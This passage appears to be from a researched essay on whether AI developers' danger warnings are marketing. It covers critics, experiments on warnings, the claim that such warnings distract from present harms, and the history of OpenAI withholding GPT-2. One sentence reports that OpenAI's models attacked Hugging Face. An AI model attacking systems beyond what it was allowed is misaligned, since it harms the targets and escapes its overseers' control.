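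The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who promise paradise from AI and people who predict doom share a mistaken belief in its immense power. Their objection fails where a model has been shown to have the dangerous skill, but it is fair to raise about warnings that extrapolate far beyond any test.

In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and describes how the warnings have changed. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of existential risk. By 2026 he and his peers were talking more about lost jobs and computer security, and Anthropic had just offered its Mythos model only to selected companies. Olson says the strategy has "worked brilliantly". Sales did grow while the warnings circulated, but the models were also becoming much more useful,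 so sales growth alone doesn't show how much the warnings contributed.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such publicity "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on the danger that its trucks will burst into flames, and regretting that it can't do anything while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies should stop at once and try to stop everyone else if they believe that their products may cause widespread harm, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

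Newport's dilemma leaves out a developer that thinks disaster is possible but unlikely, and that expects a more careless rival to take its place if it stops. That developer may be wrong or self-serving, but it isn't lying. The comparison with Ford also works partly against Newport. If Ford knew that its trucks caught fire, American law would require it to report the defect, and keeping silent would be worse than publishing. But the law would also require Ford to repair the trucks, which is harder than reporting the defect, so Newport has a stronger case against a company that only publishes its fears.

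A reader replied to Newport that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business endangered humanity and worked hard to conceal it. Those companies had nothing to gain by advertising global warming, because it doesn't make petrol a better fuel. But a model's ability to break into computers is evidence of a better AI, so a warning about it can also advertise the model.

### Would it be a foolish plot?

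Alexander says that if AI companies really were raising alarm for profit, the plots would be "incredibly dumb". There is a good case for that view, because frightened people rarely just buy the product. They may ask their government to ban it. Officials who believe that a model can break into banks may demand licences, delay its release or limit exports. Insurers may charge more, and lawyers may save the company's warnings to use in court. Such talk can also put people off. One of Newport's readers, a young adult tired of hearing about a coming technological upheaval, replied that most ordinary people don't want one.

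But a strategy that is foolish for an industry can still be profitable for one company. Suppose there are five developers, and one makes a frightening announcement that brings it attention worth $50 million. The announcement also leads to rules that cost the industry $200 million, split equally. The developer pays $40 million of that and comes out $10 million ahead. If all five make such announcements, each gains $50 million and pays $200 million. All five would have been better off if none had made one, even though each had a financial reason to. With these invented figures, Alexander is right that the strategy is foolish for the industry but wrong that it is foolish for the company. If the attention were worth only $30 million, the company would lose $10 million, and he would be right about both.

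A company's publications could become more alarming over time without anyone plotting or lying. Imagine that its researchers sincerely write ten reports on the risks of its models. Nine get little notice and one is in every newspaper. The communications staff will probably ask for more like that one, and the researchers may be glad that people are finally listening. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, criticises the industry without assuming a plot. He thinks the insiders who warn of extinction mean what they say, but that outsiders shouldn't believe them merely because they are sincere.

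### Experiments on warnings that attract

Psychologists have tested whether warnings can make products more attractive, though with television, music and cigarettes rather than AI models. They call one version of this the forbidden fruit effect. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) describes two explanations. According to reactance theory, people want to restore their freedom when they feel it is threatened, so prohibiting a product makes them want it. In commodity theory, people value a thing more when it is hard to get. Commodity theory would apply most directly to a model that only a few approved companies may use.

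In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave 360 American college students one-paragraph descriptions of 12 invented television films and found that warning labels made the violent ones more attractive. In an earlier British experiment with nine rock albums, students ranked one album higher after reading that it was the only one legally obscene in Great Britain. However, a 2003 review by Bushman and Joanne Cantor found an average effect size of 0.25 among males and practically zero (0.003) among females. The effect increased from the age of about 8 to about 22 and then declined, so warnings may not strongly attract the people who buy software for banks.

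Most of these studies also made the warning unusually conspicuous. Bushman and Stack printed theirs in capitals between asterisks, for a film the students knew almost nothing else about. Gosselt and colleagues instead showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real games and DVDs, with or without the usual small symbols for age limits, violence, sex and bad language. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. A 1992 study with real album covers even found that a warning label put young people off.

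AI announcements resemble both kinds of experiment. A member of the public who reads a frightening headline knows little else about the model, much like Bushman and Stack's students. A company deciding whether to pay for the model can compare prices and test results and try it on its own work, so the warning is a small part of what it knows. If the effect carries over at all, it should increase a model's fame more than its sales.

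Another experiment comes closer to advertising, because the warning appeared in the seller's own advertisement. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, let people buy products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners after seeing advertisements with or without a warning of side effects. The warning reduced purchases made straight away, but it increased purchases if delivery was three months off or if two weeks had passed since people saw the advertisement. Their explanation is that distance in time makes people think in more general terms, so they give less weight to the side effects and more to the seller's apparent honesty. In *Warnings About Risky Side Effects Can Boost Sales*, Carmon suggests that the finding also matters for medical procedures and investments.

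AI developers often describe a model before most customers can use it, so there is a delay between the warning and the purchase, but buyers may not trust the warning. A cigarette warning seems honest because it appears to hurt the seller, while a buyer who has read Olson or Newport may think that an AI warning helps the seller. The harm also falls on different people, since smoking endangers the smoker, but the main victims of a model that breaks into computers would be people who never bought it.

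### Share prices and sales

No published study appears to isolate the effect of danger warnings on an AI developer's sales, share price or recruitment. Economists would normally start with an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected without it. If a company's shares usually move in step with a technology index, and they rise 5% on a day when the index rises 2%, the unexplained rise is 3 percentage points. Averaging such differences over many announcements can show how investors react.

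This method has been hard to apply to AI developers. When Marcus wrote in October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet listed its shares, so their earlier warnings left no share-price movements to study. Google has been listed for much longer, but price movements caused by its advertising business can easily hide the effect of a warning about one model. The announcements also mix several pieces of news. Suppose a developer says that its new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws, that this is dangerous, and that it will lose sales because only selected customers may use the model. If its share price rose by 3%, an economist could not tell which piece of news investors liked. Usage figures have the same weakness, because a model that comes with a warning is usually also new and better than the last one.

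An experiment could test why a danger warning might make a model more attractive to buyers. Researchers could show several hundred corporate buyers the same description of a model at the same price, and add a danger warning for a randomly chosen half. Some warnings could concern skill at breaking into computers and others a tendency to disobey. Within each group, the researchers could hide the model's test scores from some buyers. If the critics are right, the skill warning should raise what buyers are willing to pay even when they can see the scores. If it does so only when the scores are hidden, buyers are treating the warning as a clue to ability, and a developer could get the same benefit by publishing the scores.

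## Whether talk of future danger draws attention from present harms

Critics also accuse AI companies of using warnings of future danger to distract people from what AI already does to workers, the environment, privacy and people in war zones. Some add that such warnings make the public feel only the companies understand the technology well enough to control it. The accusation is mostly about warnings of human extinction, but it also bears on dangerous capability findings, because developers cite what today's models can do as evidence of what later ones might do.

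### Tobacco's doubt and AI's alarm

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies make an uncertain harm look enormous so that documented problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem small beside it. Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, contrasts this with how tobacco companies made a proven harm look uncertain. According to the article, executives of several American cigarette companies met in December 1953, worried that the government would act on new evidence about smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

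Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised American companies' voluntary rules. She then pushed to weaken the Act. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since the European Union still adopted the Act in 2024, and von der Leyen could have wanted to weaken it for other reasons, such as a fear of falling behind American companies. Kayser-Bril doesn't insist on a conspiracy, and thinks it more likely that executives saw the power of the story and kept telling it.

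The contrast with tobacco is also only partial, because technology companies still dispute evidence of harm when it suits them. Kayser-Bril mentions that in March 2026 experts for Meta and YouTube told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Some technology companies also argue that talk of future danger distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that he doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was publishing open weights at the time and had a commercial reason to oppose rules based on catastrophic risk.

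In *Tech Futures*, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) argues that AI companies spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about their own products to show that only the inventor can be trusted to design and even regulate them. Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, used the phrase in the 1970s to complain about what IBM's sales staff were spreading about his company's machines. Kherroubi Garcia's main example is Anthropic, which withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and formed a consortium to prepare defenders for it.

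That comparison is incomplete, because IBM's frightened customers bought from IBM, whereas someone frightened by Anthropic's model may want the government to take charge of it. The strategy works only if people also trust the company to manage the danger, and most Americans don't. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 24% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none. The poll also found that 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards, even if these slowed development. The theory may still hold for officials, who can depend on a company's expertise without trusting it.

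Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the most concrete case that talk of future danger draws attention from present harms. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she says Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres' effect on the environment, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or warfare, where AI systems "are already used to kill people". The linguist Emily Bender adds the exploitation of workers to these harms in a BBC interview quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In response to the ABC report, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, but neither reply addressed military use.

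Hacking doesn't belong on Shoker's list, though. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, one reason he gave was that OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face two months earlier, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). His warning about the future drew attention to a present harm. It's harder to see how such a warning would draw attention to a data centre's water use or a worker's low pay.

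### The argument step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets the argument out formally. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

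They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives were already influential because they were rich and powerful. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also argue that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. They concede that some distraction is possible, since people who fear catastrophe may not want to fund work such as cleaning bias out of training data, which may do nothing to prevent one.

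One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium, so people on this side of the argument have interests too. A bigger weakness is that the examples show only that present harms still get attention. Even if California passed five laws on deepfakes, it might have passed eight without the talk of extinction.

### An experiment with headlines

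Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of future danger has this effect on individuals. They ran three randomised online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

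The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms changed compared with the control group. The p-value, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested, is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

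| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
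| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which is about 5% of the scale's range and has a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The fall didn't recur in the larger third study, but that study had no British participants, so an effect in Britain remains possible. Overall, the results count against the idea that frightening headlines make people care less about present harms.

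Polls from 2026 had similar results. In Quinnipiac's survey, taken after a month of warnings about rogue AI, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a June poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

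The experiment can't settle Shoker's complaint. Hoes and Gilardi emphasise bias, misinformation and lost jobs as immediate harms, whereas Shoker and Bender are also concerned about war and pollution. Participants read a handful of headlines once, while real readers may see them for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without choosing between them, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accordingly treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

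### Hearings and newspaper pages

More talk of catastrophe need not mean less talk of present harms, even in a parliament. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it uses four of them for catastrophic risks instead, only six are left for present harms. But if alarm about catastrophe persuades the committee to hold 20 hearings, eight of them on catastrophic risks, then 12 are about present harms. That is two more than before, although their share has fallen from 100% to 60%. A critic who cited the smaller share and a company that cited the larger total would both be correct.

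Politicians certainly discussed the risk of extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where it came up before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but compare it to a climate summit, which naturally puts global warming ahead of habitat loss.

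*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in more than one category. Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and about half of those dealt with economic risks such as lost jobs. Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. The sorting was fairly rough and the sample left out articles behind paywalls, but these problems are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

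These figures don't suggest that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of jobs or privacy. They give more support to Bender's complaint about the environment, since existential risks got almost four times as much coverage as environmental harm. In right-leaning outlets the figures were 9.1% for existential risks and 0.7% for environmental harm. But journalists may neglect AI's environmental harm for reasons unrelated to extinction.

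The 7.2% probably leaves out many reports of dangerous capability findings. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same team, puts cyberattacks in a category called malicious actors and misuse, which appeared in 31.1% of American articles on AI's negative effects. A story about a model that breaks into computers would most likely fall in that category. Neither study compares coverage before and after a particular warning, and the data end before the much louder warnings of 2026. To test for crowding out, researchers would need to count articles about a topic such as surveillance in the weeks after a major announcement and compare the total with the number expected without the announcement.

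### When people stop believing warnings

Exaggerated warnings could also lead people to ignore true ones. Suppose a hospital can shut down part of its network for a week at a cost of $1 million, and that a successful attack would cost it $10 million. Shutting down is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 10% chance of being true. If one warning in five has proved true, the hospital should act. If developers issue so many false alarms that only one in 12 is true, it should ignore them all, including the true one. The hospital would then ignore a careful developer's warnings too, unless it could tell that developer apart from rivals that exaggerate.

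Research on weather warnings supports this fear only in part. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a study of coastal residents ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, found that a false alarm the first time had little effect on whether people left the second time. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reported a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They followed advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but more when it came with a numerical probability. The phrase OpenAI used about Astra,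 "cannot rule out", doesn't include a numerical probability.

False alarms are also harder to recognise in AI than in tornado forecasting, where a tornado either arrives or doesn't. If nobody uses a new model to attack a bank, the danger may have been imaginary or the safeguards may have worked. People who can't check whether past warnings were right have to rely on their opinion of whoever is giving the warning.

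So far, Americans' low opinion of AI companies hasn't stopped them from fearing AI. In the Quinnipiac survey that found so little trust in the companies' leaders, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a September poll for Politico of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26% thought that AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", but people may have formed their fears independently. Distrust can even add to fear, because someone who thinks a company is careless has more reason to fear what it makes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73%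 worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. None of these polls followed the same people before and after a false alarm, so they can't rule out that exaggeration has somewhat reduced trust in developers.

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's call for slower development, President Trump posted that talk of AI seizing control of the world or wiping out humanity was a "HOAX". ABC News reports that he later suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. He seemed to be discounting the AI warnings because of an earlier warning he considered false, but climate change is real, and AI developers didn't discover it. Trump also had other reasons to reject the warnings, since he had long resisted regulating AI and said that limits would help China. His posts therefore don't show that earlier exaggeration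 by developers made him distrust them.

He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Kayser-Bril and Kherroubi Garcia find such calls suspicious and conclude that the executives must expect to gain from them, whereas Trump took them as a sign of poor business sense. Many of his supporters were less sceptical about the danger. In the Politico poll, 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

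## GPT-2 and the practice of withholding models as too dangerous

A developer that thinks its model is dangerous can keep it closed, letting people use it only through the developer's own computers or not at all. This is an obvious precaution, but several of the largest AI companies also earn their money by selling access to closed models. OpenAI made the first widely disputed decision to withhold a model in February 2019, when it declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text.

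### What secrecy is worth

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model that costs $1 per unit of work to run, and customers pay $3 per unit. If the developer keeps the weights secret and sells 100 million units, it makes $200 million after running costs, or $100 million after training costs too. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model without having paid to train it. Competition might push the price down to $1.20 and leave the developer with half the customers. It would then make $10 million after running costs and lose $90 million overall. In this invented example, keeping the weights secret is worth $190 million to the developer.

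The developer may also hide its methods, such as the model's size and training data. A rival then has to work these out by experiment, and many experiments fail. Claiming that the model is dangerous gives the developer a public-spirited reason for both kinds of secrecy.

Secrecy also makes the claim harder to check, because the developer chooses who may test the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the testers instead, partly because testers chosen by the developer may seem to risk losing their early access if they share unflattering results.

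### The announcement of February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text, using 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists harmful uses that OpenAI could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, and mass-producing abusive or fake posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper.

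OpenAI was open about the model's weaknesses in its post. GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI also disclosed that it had chosen the published samples by hand. It called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss when to publish. But the post offered little evidence about misuse. The closest example was that OpenAI could train the model further to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

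Many headlines went further than OpenAI's post. Wired, for example, called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI had sent material to selected journalists in advance, on condition that none of them published before a set time. OpenAI later explained that it hadn't known the model to be dangerous but couldn't be sure that it wasn't, and that it was more worried about text generators in general. The Next Web blames journalists for the headlines, and OpenAI for mixing news about one model with a discussion of publication ethics in the same email.

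### Nine months of tests

In May 2019 OpenAI began to describe its approach as staged release, which means releasing a model in steps while watching for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, presents this as the company's plan from the start. But in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review describes the May announcement as a revision.

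| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Average credibility of its news stories (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not in this study |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. For each of the three larger versions, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. Two hundred people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The difference in scores between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between America and North Korea, but none of the readers said they thought a machine had written their story. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*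 also reports an earlier test, in which a person first picked out good samples. In one group of readers, 72% found those articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. These versions produced propaganda that mostly kept to the ideology and vocabulary of the texts. GROVER, an existing detector that had been good at recognising ordinary GPT-2 text, missed most of this propaganda, though it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's.

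OpenAI's simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% accurate on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector reached about 95%, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them written by GPT-2, and its detector is 95% accurate on both human and machine text. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

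Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and it saw no sign that they had written any code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". They admit that they couldn't see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

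OpenAI published the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* says that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The post adds that other developers had released larger models since August, and that publishing the full model would help people build detectors and would complete a test case of staged release. Most of the post's other findings are worrying. Readers found the text convincing, extremists could adapt the model, and detection was difficult. OpenAI had become less worried mainly because it had seen little sign of harmful use.

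A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could reach a dangerous model through a series of small increases that each seem acceptable. The average score rose by only 0.19 points from the third version of GPT-2 to the fourth, but it had risen by 0.65 from the second to the third, which OpenAI had already released in August.

### Critics and defenders

Zachary Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, agreed that fake text was a risk. In 2015 he had trained a network to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he thought that any of dozens of equally strong labs could have produced GPT-2 within a month or two, and that withholding it therefore achieved nothing. He found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried, and thought it likely that the company had also orchestrated the coverage.

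Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*, she argued that withholding the model hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying it. Another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. EFF, the American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous risk assessment.

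Some critics underrated the model. Lipton called it "slightly bigger, slightly more coherent" than its predecessors. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which supported withholding it, cites LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a word from a long passage. The usual measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. The previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and humans score between 1 and 2.

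Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, defended the decision by saying the company wasn't confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. OpenAI also argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as biologists and computer security researchers already did, and that GPT-2 could serve as a case study. This is a good argument, because researchers who are used to publishing everything may not start holding back when a really dangerous model appears. But people who run a practice exercise normally tell everyone that it is one. OpenAI did call its decision an experiment, though readers who saw only the headlines wouldn't have known that.

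### Students with free computing time

In mid-2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full model using free computing time from Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he decided against it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI then helped him find out how good his copy was. In his *Addendum*, he reported a LAMBADA perplexity of 109, far worse than GPT-2's 8.6, and doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. Leahy had nothing to sell and had overstated his model's ability by honest mistake. He had assumed that it matched the original because he had used similar code and at least as much hardware.

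In August, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests (*OpenGPT-2*). Neither student had worked on language models before. The training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The team argued that withholding GPT-2 could protect people only if it was hard to copy, and that a public copy would help others build detectors. To train their model, they rebuilt OpenAI's secret dataset from links on Reddit. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were downloading their version of the dataset almost 500,000 times a month.

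Withholding the full model delayed a public equivalent by about six months. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, most of which hadn't published their copies. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, suspects in *Import AI 375* (2024) that fewer people would have copied the model if OpenAI had published it, because some wanted to prove the company wrong. Copying it also became much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that he could train a slightly better model for about $73 in January 2026.

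### Judging the forecast, the decision and the publicity

OpenAI's forecast was right about the kinds of harm but wrong about when they would come and how serious they would be. Clark writes that every misuse on the 2019 list happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that the effects had so far been milder than he expected. The most disruptive use by 2024, mass-producing low-grade text to make money online, wasn't on OpenAI's list. The February post was cautious, describing what people might do with "systems like GPT-2", but by withholding the model OpenAI implied, with little evidence, that the danger was near.

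The decision to wait is easier to defend than the forecast. OpenAI didn't know how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and it could release the model later but couldn't take it back once released. Outside researchers went nine months without the full model, though they had the smaller versions in the meantime. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because OpenAI couldn't have known in February how the model would be used. But it could have run more tests before the announcement. Clark now partly agrees with EFF's complaint, and cites as an example OpenAI's warning about impersonation, which no experiment supported.

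In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had left the company by then, replied that this expectation had played no part in the decision, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage feared the company was preparing to release models unless someone could prove an imminent danger. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi warns against concluding that OpenAI simply looked silly in 2019 without asking exactly what the mistake was. By 2025 OpenAI had a large business that depended on frequent releases, so it had a financial reason to make its earlier caution look excessive.

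The publicity is the hardest part to defend. OpenAI could have shown the model to security researchers and arranged the outside studies before the announcement. Instead it briefed the press, and the coverage attracted some of the people it feared would misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the forum discussions of misuse to media attention after the announcement. OpenAI needed some publicity to start a debate about publishing, but researchers could have had that debate without journalists seeing the model first.

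OpenAI gained attention from the episode, but it didn't sell access to GPT-2, and after nine months it gave the model away. It was a non-profit when it made the announcement, but it created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The publicity may have helped attract investors, although the quality of the research would have attracted them too.

### What insiders said in private

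Private remarks can be better evidence of belief than a blog post, because the speaker isn't trying to impress customers. In January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Elon Musk and others that the organisation should become less open as it came closer to building powerful AI, because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use published research to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk. Sutskever was therefore making a safety argument for secrecy three years before GPT-2.

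Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, seems to have been more worried. Alexander says he constantly insisted inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release. Amodei led a group that put safety first, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, led one that put business first and usually won. Alexander cites the New Yorker's account of a 2017 presentation in which Page Hedley, an ethics adviser Amodei had hired, proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

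These accounts call for some caution, because Hedley was recalling an old quarrel and Alexander was arguing that AI companies' fears are genuine. They suggest that at least one of the GPT-2 post's authors believed the warning, and that some of Amodei's colleagues judged proposals by whether they would help OpenAI compete. The same decision could have satisfied both groups for different reasons.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

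OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. In 2020 the company described its design in a paper but did not release the weights, and in June it began offering access through an online service that customers would pay for. OpenAI gave three reasons: revenue would fund its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused the service. The last reason is sound, since a company can't cut off someone who has a copy of the weights. But a closed service also lets a developer charge users as well as block them.

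In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft could build the model directly into its products, while everyone else had to use it through OpenAI's service. Safety doesn't explain why OpenAI agreed in advance to exclude every other company, however careful, though it could justify sharing a model with only a few carefully chosen partners. Exclusivity was valuable to Microsoft because its competitors couldn't get the same access.

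When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped describing the model's design. It left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years.

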